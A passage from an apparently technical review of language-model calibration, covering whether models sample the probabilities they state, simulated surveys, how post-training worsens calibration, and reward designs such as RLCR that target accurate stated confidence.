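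In all three groups of tasks, averaging agreement and stated confidence from two replies ranked answers better than either score alone from eight. If two replies agree and state an average confidence of 0.90, their combined score is (1 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95. If they disagree and the confidence in the selected answer is 0.95, the combined score is (0.5 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.725. Agreement separates questions where the replies match from those where they differ, and stated confidence ranks the questions within each of these sets. The exact weights made little difference as long as both scores contributed.

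The benefit was largest where stated probability and agreement among replies were least correlated. Their rank correlation was low with two replies, especially in mathematics, and rose as Del and colleagues added more replies. They measured only ranking, so their results do not show whether answers with a stated probability or an agreement of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano. They drew 16 samples per question and chose an answer by vote. The chosen answer was correct 73.1% of the time when each sample had one vote, and 78.3% of the time when each vote was weighted by the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10. The unweighted vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the different prompt may have contributed to the improvement, although asking for confidence had not affected accuracy in their main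 experiments.

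## Testing whether a model samples the distribution it states

The comparisons so far have used questions with a right answer. When a prompt instead asks for a random draw, as in the coin-flip example, the answer frequencies should match the stated probabilities. A large difference between them is a real conflict.

An experimenter can test whether a model samples the distribution it states by asking it to describe the distribution in one call, asking for a single draw in each of many separate calls, and comparing the draws with the description. The test does not show whether a draw expresses a belief, but it still matters to researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents, because they treat each call as a draw from a population.

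### One answer in 200 calls

Jang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate calls for each target distribution. When told to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model therefore used the percentages only to pick the more probable option. When told to answer 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded numbers but answered 1 every time.

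The table shows total variation distances from five targets. A model that always gives the target's most probable answer has a distance of 1 minus that answer's probability, which is a useful benchmark.

| Target | Always the most probable answer | GPT-4o, one draw per call | GPT-4o, stated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even odds on 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.743 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.020 |
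| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.010 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.025 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.035 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o's draws were hardly better than the benchmark, but its stated probabilities scored about as well as possible. To score them, Jang and colleagues had ordinary software draw 200 samples from the stated distribution. Even a perfect sampler would be about 0.04 from these targets on average after that many draws.

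Seven changes to the prompt made little difference, and the mean distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The changes included telling the model how often it had given each answer, naming the bias, and showing it 20 example draws in the right proportions.

One of the seven had the model carry out a sampling algorithm in writing, by writing a random number between 0 and 1 and then choosing the outcome whose range contained that number. On the 70/30 task, this means answering A for any number below 0.7. The numbers GPT-4o wrote all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so following the algorithm correctly led it to answer A every time. On the 50/20/10/10/10 task, its answer matched the number it had written in only 20% of calls.

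The algorithm fails because the numbers are not random enough. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

The sampling software supplies the randomness, so the model only has to give "A" a token probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3. GPT-4o's token probabilities were far from these values.

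Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the two most probable options, which determines the odds between them at any temperature *T*:

P(A) / P(B) = *e*^(gap/*T*)

On the 70/30 task, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B was 14.75, so at temperature 1 the odds in favour of A are about 2.5 million to 1. At temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, they are still about 1,600 to 1. Odds of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. A temperature that high would also flatten the distribution over the rest of the vocabulary, so most samples would probably contain neither A nor B.

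For the prompt that asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability, the gap was 9.21. If there is any gap, no finite temperature can make the odds even.

Instructing the model to draw at random with a 70/30 target made the problem worse. The gap between A and B was 6.50 without a target in the prompt and more than twice that with one, as if the model had treated the percentages as a reason to choose A.

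### When the prompt contains the answer

In all of these tasks the prompt gives the target distribution, so a model that reads "70% A, 30% B" can state it perfectly by repeating two numbers. GPT-4o's low distance for stated probabilities therefore shows that it understood the prompt, but it is weak evidence of any other knowledge. Its failure to sample from the distribution is still informative, because the prompt had given it the right numbers.

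Jang and colleagues also asked for lists of 20 draws in a single reply, which takes slightly more than copying. These lists matched the targets with a mean distance of 0.03, but they were not random samples either. When the target was equal odds on the numbers 1 to 5, ten lists combined contained each number exactly 40 times, for a distance of 0. Two hundred independent draws would typically be about 0.06 away. The items also came in nearly the same order in every list. The model was writing out the proportions in another form. When the prompt asked for a list of only one item, the distance rose to between 0.30 and 0.60.

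### Survey questions

Survey questions avoid this weakness because the prompt does not contain the results. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions, each with five ordered options, from OpinionQA, a dataset built on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They estimated the distribution of answers in two ways.

The simulated survey used 100 short profiles of people, each giving the person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered each question once as each person, and the answers were pooled. For the description, GPT-4o estimated in a single call what share of the population would choose each option. The average distance from the real results was 0.46 for the simulated respondents and 0.22 for the description.

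Only one of the two methods uses personas, so unrepresentative personas could also have caused the gap. Jang and colleagues checked this by giving the personas the characteristics of people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.484, no smaller than before.

A more likely cause is that each persona's answers varied too little. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times it was asked. That would be reasonable for one real person, but each persona was described by only six characteristics, which many people share. The simulated survey leaves out most of the disagreement among those people.

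The description was more accurate than the simulated respondents even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with a distance of 0.339 compared with 0.494. Choosing the questions this way puts the description at a disadvantage, so this is strong evidence that it does better even when the model doesn't know the results well. However, Pew publishes its results, and some may have been in the model's training data. The description could be less accurate for a new survey or a population that people have written little about.

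These distances compare each method with the human results. Jang and colleagues also compared the methods with each other for two small open models. The distance between the simulated respondents' pooled answers and the model's own description was 0.507 for Qwen3-8B and 0.556 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Answer frequencies from simulated respondents therefore poorly predict what these models would state about the population.

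#### Varying the question

Some simulations need a separate answer from each respondent rather than a description of the whole population. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt between calls. This lowered GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words gave 13% of the improvement.

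When the original answers hardly vary, adding any variation will tend to reduce the distance, so the lower distance alone does not show that the new answers are more realistic. The differences between groups are better evidence. Over 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.573 to 0.678, whereas random noise would have obscured these gaps. However, the resulting frequencies are averages over many different prompts, and the model may be nearly certain of its answer to each one.

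### Results from other models

Jang and colleagues repeated the drawing test on five other models. The table gives the total variation distance for each target.

| Model | Even odds on 1 to 5 | Fair coin | 70/30 | 40/10/0/10/40 | 50/20/10/10/10 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.295 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.600 | 0.055 | 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.490 | 0.35 |
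| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.365 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.735 | 0.269 | 0.140 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.47 |

When asked for lists of 20, all five models stayed within 0.05 of every target. The gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it also occurs in models other than GPT-4o, but its size varies widely. GPT-5.4 had the lowest mean distance. In 200 calls asking for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from uniform sampling. Its most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time to the same request.

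All five models are older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the problem may be shrinking in some model families, but one model does not establish a trend. Jang and colleagues traced the failure through the stages of post-training, which the next section covers.

The same problem appears when the request is part of a longer piece of writing. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) gave models target distributions for details such as a person's height and the colour of a coat. The target standard deviation for height was 10 cm, but every model's was between about 1 and 6 cm. Llama-3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although all colours were supposed to be equally likely. Models did somewhat better when they generated many draws in one context, where they could compensate for earlier draws.

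### The earlier finding

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They asked models to estimate how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, had answered survey questions. The questions came from political surveys, international surveys, and a new set about which books people would like to read. They compared stated percentages, a sequence of 30 simulated answers in one reply, and the token probabilities of the answer options. The table shows each method's average distance from the real answers.

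| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, better than any of the token probabilities. The difference between stated percentages and sequences is smaller, and some of it arises because the sequences are short. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

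Token probabilities did much better after Meister and colleagues rescaled them with a temperature. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296. This doesn't contradict the result about GPT-4o, because a researcher who already has the probabilities can apply any temperature, however high. Flattening the probabilities completely would have given a distance of 0.363, so the lower distances must come partly from how the models ranked the options. Rescaling had little effect for Llama 3 70B.

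On the political and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages had an average distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed how others had answered. These results do not mean that models know public opinion well. Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor at predicting the views of the opposing party, and that nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

### Completing a description of an event

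Reading a model's token probabilities is another way, besides asking for a draw, to test whether it uses probabilities it can state. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave models the start of a text about a chance event and read the token probabilities of the possible outcomes. They also asked multiple-choice questions about the probabilities of the same outcomes. The 2026 journal version covers ten open-weight models.

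When a text described a fair six-sided die and stopped just before the result, Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities. But when Jang and colleagues asked the same model to draw evenly from 1 to 5, it had a distance of 0.735. At temperature 1, token probabilities and answer frequencies must agree for the same prompt, so the difference most likely comes from how the two prompts presented the task. A model that collapses to one answer when asked for a draw may still have a reasonable distribution when it continues a story.

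However, that distribution was easily disturbed. When the text mentioned an earlier roll of the same die, the model's probabilities for the next roll shifted towards or away from the earlier result, although the two rolls were independent. Most of the other models showed a similar effect. The models also favoured the option labelled A. When there were two equally likely options, A and B, they gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. When there were six, they gave A between 0.24 and 0.79 instead of 0.17.

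In one example, a prompt gave rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among surgical-ward staff and other hospital staff, then introduced Sam, a hospital worker whose ward it did not specify. Weighting the rates by the size of each group gives Sam a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. When Llama-3.3-70B had to choose the probability of anxiety from a list, it gave the correct option a token probability of 0.9996. But when it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 0.99, even though burnout was more likely.

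The model had to complete the sentence with the most likely condition, not draw one at random as with the die, so it should have put nearly all its probability on burnout. Completing the sentence was also harder than answering the multiple-choice question, because it required three weighted averages and a comparison instead of one average, and the model had to name the condition before writing out any of that work. The example shows that a model can state a correct probability and still complete a sentence incorrectly, but the error may reflect the lack of written reasoning more than a conflict between channels.

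Mondal and colleagues rescaled the probabilities over the permitted outcomes. This made little difference for the dice, because other tokens had an average probability of 0.02 or less in every model. But for the questions about medical conditions, other tokens averaged 0.249 in one Mistral model, which often put the condition in bold.

### The right average with too little variety

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on *BehaviorBench*, a set of tests that uses data from economic games, personality questionnaires and research papers. They compared the models' answers with those of real people, both for individuals and for the distribution across the population. They did not ask the models to describe the distributions, so their results apply only to sampling.

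General-purpose models came closer to the population's average but understated how much people differ. Models trained specifically on data about human behaviour preserved more of this variety but were often worse at predicting individuals.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose half the players in a game choose 20 and half choose 80. A model that always answers 50 has the right average but no variety, while a model that answers 30 half the time and 90 half the time has the right variety but an average that is 10 too high. Huang and colleagues measured the match between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second model scores better on this measure despite its wrong average, because its distance is 10 and the first model's is 30.

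A model is not always at fault when its answers vary too little in these tests. In many of the tasks, it must give its best guess of what a particular person did, based on a description of that person, and best guesses vary less than real behaviour does. The clearest test of sampling is the task in which the model gets only the rules of a game and must give a player's choice, because the prompt contains nothing about the individual.

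Huang and colleagues also found that training on a wide range of behavioural data could improve individual predictions and the match to the population at the same time, so improving one does not have to worsen the other.

### Training a model to draw

When software can do the sampling, the simplest remedy is to ask the model for the probabilities and have the software draw from them. Arabi and colleagues instead trained the model's token probabilities to match the target distribution. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one a reward. Training then makes responses more probable if their reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below.

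In mathematics, each response can be rewarded for a correct answer. When a model samples from a target distribution, any outcome the target allows is valid, so only a group of responses can be scored on how well it matches the target. Giving every response in the group that same score, such as minus the group's total variation distance from the target, has no effect on training, because the group's average reward is subtracted from each response's reward. If every response receives −0.2, the average is also −0.2, and subtracting it leaves zero for all of them.

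Arabi and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing four groups of 64 responses. This gave only a weak signal, because every response in a group still received the same credit whether its outcome was too common or too rare. Outside one family of distributions with many rare outcomes, the median distance on the training targets started and ended at 0.55.

#### A reward for each sample

Their solution gives each sample its own reward. If sample *i* has outcome *x*, its reward is

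2 × (*q*(*x*) − frequency of *x* among the other samples)

where *q*(*x*) is the target probability of *x*. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of ten samples contains nine As and one B.

| | Each A | The B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Frequency among the other nine samples | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Reward minus the group average of −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.88 |

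Training on this group makes B more probable and A less probable. On average over many groups, the frequency of *x* among the other samples equals π(*x*), the model's probability of *x*. The expected reward is therefore 2(*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)), which is positive when the model produces *x* too rarely, negative when too often, and zero when the probabilities match. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the method subtracts the group average, the expected update follows the direction of steepest descent for the squared error Σ(π(*x*) − *q*(*x*))². Subtracting the average slightly biases the update towards fewer outcomes. With groups of 64, this bias moves the best achievable distribution at most 0.016 from the target.

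The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. With groups of 64 and a reward of only +1 or −1, the probability of an outcome with a target of 0.001 would keep rising until it reached about 0.011. On the distributions with many rare outcomes, training with the sign alone ended at a median distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward.

#### Results

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about an hour on one graphics card. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target.

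The table shows results on five families of distributions that the model had not seen in training. Excess distance is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would have after the same number of draws. The last two columns give scores on MMLU's exam questions and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
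| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Reward for each sample | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Supervised training did better than training with the new reward on new parameters within most of the familiar distribution families, with an excess distance of 0.094 compared with 0.161. But it considerably weakened the model's other abilities, which training with the new reward left almost unchanged. On unfamiliar families, training with the new reward removed only about a third of the error.

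The improvement was larger on simpler tasks with at most six options. After separate training on draws from urns and on national opinion surveys, the excess distance fell by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds. It fell by 61% to 72% on book preferences, which the training did not include. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

Arabi and colleagues then removed the stated probabilities from the urn and opinion prompts, so that the model had to infer the distribution from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The excess distance still fell by 56% to 69%, so the model had learned more than how to turn percentages in a prompt into draws.

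The method may be harder to apply to a model that almost always gives the same answer. If every sample in a group is A, all receive the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero again. At GPT-4o's odds of 2.5 million to 1 in favor of A on the 70/30 task, only about one in 40,000 groups of 64 samples would contain a B. Training on other prompts might help with this one, but the small Qwen model's results do not show whether it would, because that model started with much more varied answers.

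They also don't show whether the trained model draws from the distribution it would state. Before training, the model could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of six families. But when asked to list outcomes with their probabilities, it produced lists with a median distance of 0.71 from the targets, about as bad as its draws. A model this small can write out a distribution very different from the one in the prompt, and the training rewards only a match with the one in the prompt.

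## How post-training changes each channel

Base models often have well-calibrated token probabilities, and post-training usually makes them worse. Post-trained models also vary their answers less over repeated samples and state higher confidence when asked. These changes don't all have the same cause, because each stage of post-training rewards something different.

### Token probabilities

The 2022 paper that introduced P(True), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A brief test in the same paper suggested that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were less well calibrated. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's 2023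 report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training and showed the same decline.

Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and made them less useful for choosing which answers to trust. In their explanation, reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the answers people prefer most, instead of matching how often each answer is right.

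A chat model has usually had both instruction tuning (training on example responses) and RLHF, so comparing it with its base model can't show which one worsened calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the two in order on LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and exam questions. Three subsequent rounds of RLHF did not make it significantly worse.

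Examples that a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks did more damage than the same number written by volunteers, perhaps because the generated examples were more alike. The damage also grew with nearly every extra pass through the data. It was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

That last result makes the finding about RLHF less convincing, because Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computation. LoRA may have prevented damage that full RLHF would have done.

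Newer models show the same overall decline. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the token probabilities of the option letters on MMLU for six models. They tested the tuned models first with the same plain prompt as the base models, then with the chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. The table shows the ECE in each case.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
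| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 on average. Only the weights differed in this comparison, so a change of scoring context can't explain the increase. The chat template added another 0.027. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. In each family the larger model had the lower ECE after post-training, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

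Outsiders can't repeat this test on commercial models whose developers don't release the base versions, and the developers seldom publish the results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The before-and-after evidence on recent models therefore comes almost entirely from open-weight ones.

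### Why base models' answer frequencies are calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether answer frequencies are calibrated when answers with the same meaning count as one answer. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. They used two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, and tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

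Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, so an answer with a share of about 70% was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was similar for one-word and full-sentence replies, and for small and large models. This is surprising, because pretraining scores a model on each token and never on the meaning of a whole answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives its top answer a total probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Suppose also that there is only one other answer, which is right the rest of the time. The average loss from dividing the probability between the two answers is

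−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model scaled down the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer by the same factor until they added up to 0.6, this loss would fall to 0.673. The relative probabilities of each answer's wordings would stay the same, so the rest of the loss would not change. An overconfident or underconfident model can therefore always reduce its loss with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based on its confidence in its top answer, would lower its loss on the test questions.

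The proof doesn't show that pretraining finds the adjustment, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token, because it has to start shifting the probabilities at that token. A model can plausibly make this estimate for "What is the capital of France?", but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

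#### What breaks the calibration

On this account, training with a different objective need not preserve calibration. In the example above, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the top answer a probability of 0.6, but a reward for right answers is highest when the model always gives that answer. The post-trained models in the experiments were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

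Reasoning before the answer can break calibration even in a base model, because the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. With chains of thought, base models were underconfident on mathematics: on school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. For example, if a model solves every problem in 60% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, its most common answer will nearly always be right but will make up only 60% of the samples.

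Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. When the adapter predicted this distribution accurately, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is a correlation across five model sizes and three answer styles on one dataset. The explanation also applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where much of that data is wrong.

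They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning caused most of the harm.

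The two results may be compatible. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but this preserves calibration only if the loss also stays low on new questions. Several passes through a small, repetitive dataset can lower the loss on that data while raising it on new questions. That would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw more harm to calibration with more passes and more uniform examples. The two studies also measured different channels on different models, so the relative harm of each stage may depend on how developers carry it out.

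If post-training only sharpened every distribution by the same amount, a single temperature could reverse the effect. Tian and colleagues fitted one to each set of results, which lowered the calibration error of GPT-4's answer frequencies from 0.219 to 0.165 on science questions and from 0.078 to 0.067 on trivia. But no temperature can change a frequency of ten out of ten samples, so the test probably understates how much of the loss of calibration comes from uniform sharpening.

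### Random draws after each stage

Jang and colleagues tested whether post-training also damages a model's ability to draw from a distribution given in the prompt, which questions with right answers can't measure. They compared three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using the five targets from their GPT-4o experiment. After instruction tuning, the mean total variation distance from the targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

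The tuned Qwen model was as far from each of the five targets as a model that always gives the most probable answer would be. Llama improved on one target, the 70/30 draw, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised, with no RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the decline.

OLMo-2 has a public version from every stage of post-training, so outsiders can see at which stage the distance increases. The table also includes Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens of code and other non-instruction text.

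| Model | Mean distance from the targets |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2, after training on example responses | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

The result for Qwen2.5-Coder suggests that more training alone doesn't make a model worse at drawing samples. The OLMo-2 results are harder to attribute to particular methods because each stage started from the previous stage's model. For example, the smaller increase in the last stage doesn't show that reinforcement learning would do little harm to a base model.

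#### Scaling the weight update

The base models in these tests saw three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models saw only the question in a chat template. Some of the difference could therefore come from the prompts. Jang and colleagues removed this problem by using the base-style prompt throughout and changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added back a fraction α of the difference:

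weights(α) = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

The model is the base model at α = 0 and the tuned model at α = 1. Values in between apply part of the update, and 1.25 goes beyond it. The table gives the mean distance from the targets and the average probability of the model's most likely answer. The OLMo-2 rows cover only the first stage, training on example responses.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
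| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, distance | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2, top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, distance | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

Applying more of the update generally made the draws worse, which is strong evidence that the change in weights causes the decline. The prompt had a smaller effect. The tuned Qwen model had a distance of 0.459 with the base-style prompt and 0.540 with its chat template, compared with about 0.20 for the base model.

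The two families may err in different ways. A perfect sampler would give its most likely answer an average probability of 0.46 over these five targets. Qwen's average is 0.849, so it concentrates far too much probability on one answer. OLMo-2's average of 0.477 is close to this ideal, but its distance is still 0.317, so it must often favour the wrong answers, or be too certain on some targets and not certain enough on others.

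Post-training did not harm Llama-3.1's ability to write out a distribution. When asked to list 20 draws in one reply, the base model had a mean distance of 0.08 from the targets, and the tuned model had 0.06. The gap between the distributions the model could write out and its single draws therefore existed before post-training, but it grew because the single draws got worse.

### Why stated numbers rise

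Stated probabilities are less accurate than token probabilities even in base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six base models to rate every option of each exam question, the stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.393, compared with 0.096 for P(True) on the same options. After post-training, with the chat template, the error rose to 0.608 for stated percentages and 0.288 for P(True). Three of the four options for each question are wrong, so a model that states high percentages for every option has a large error.

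*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) compared two models before and after preference training, one with RLHF and the other with DPO. Each version rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The models used a wider range of scores before the training and gave mostly high scores after it.

Leng and colleagues suspected the reward model, which learns from pairs of responses with a loss of

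−log σ(*R*(preferred response) − *R*(rejected response))

where *R* is the reward and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher reward. But the responses in these datasets rarely state a confidence, so the training gives a reward model little reason to penalise a high number on a bad answer.

Leng and colleagues took pairs of identical responses and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward model consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, even when people had rejected the response. A model trained with DPO, which can rate responses in the same way, had the same bias. When the researchers put low scores on the preferred responses and high scores on the rejected ones, both models rated the rejected response higher much more often than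 before.

If training included many replies with stated scores, reward models' preference for high confidence would directly reward higher scores. But Leng and colleagues found that RLHF worsened stated confidence even when none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. The preference would then have to work indirectly, perhaps by rewarding a confident tone that carries over to numbers. The experiment shows that the preference exists, but not how much of the rise in stated numbers it causes.

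They tried two remedies, neither of which needs to know the right answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics, this lowered ECE by 0.064 and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

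where *r* is the reward for the response without its stated confidence, *m* is a running average of past rewards and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 0.5 above average, stating 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.4. For a response that scores 0.5 below average, these signs are reversed.

This formula improved calibration in the paper's experiments, but it doesn't reward accurate probabilities. The adjustment changes in proportion to *s*, so the best number to state is always 0 if the response's expected score is below average and 1 if it is above.

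### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Squaring the error solves this problem. Damani and colleagues did so in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which gives each response a reward of

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated probability. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

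*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), so the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*. With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1 earns 0.40. At *c* = *p* the expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model can't gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0.

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reports that three open reasoning models stated a probability below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training, and that high values dominated even for wrong answers. The update to each number's score is

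*π*_i × (*u*_i − *J*)

where *π*_i is the probability that the model states the number, *u*_i is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the average reward over all numbers. If a model states 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, training barely raises that number's probability, even where 0.3 would be the best answer. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

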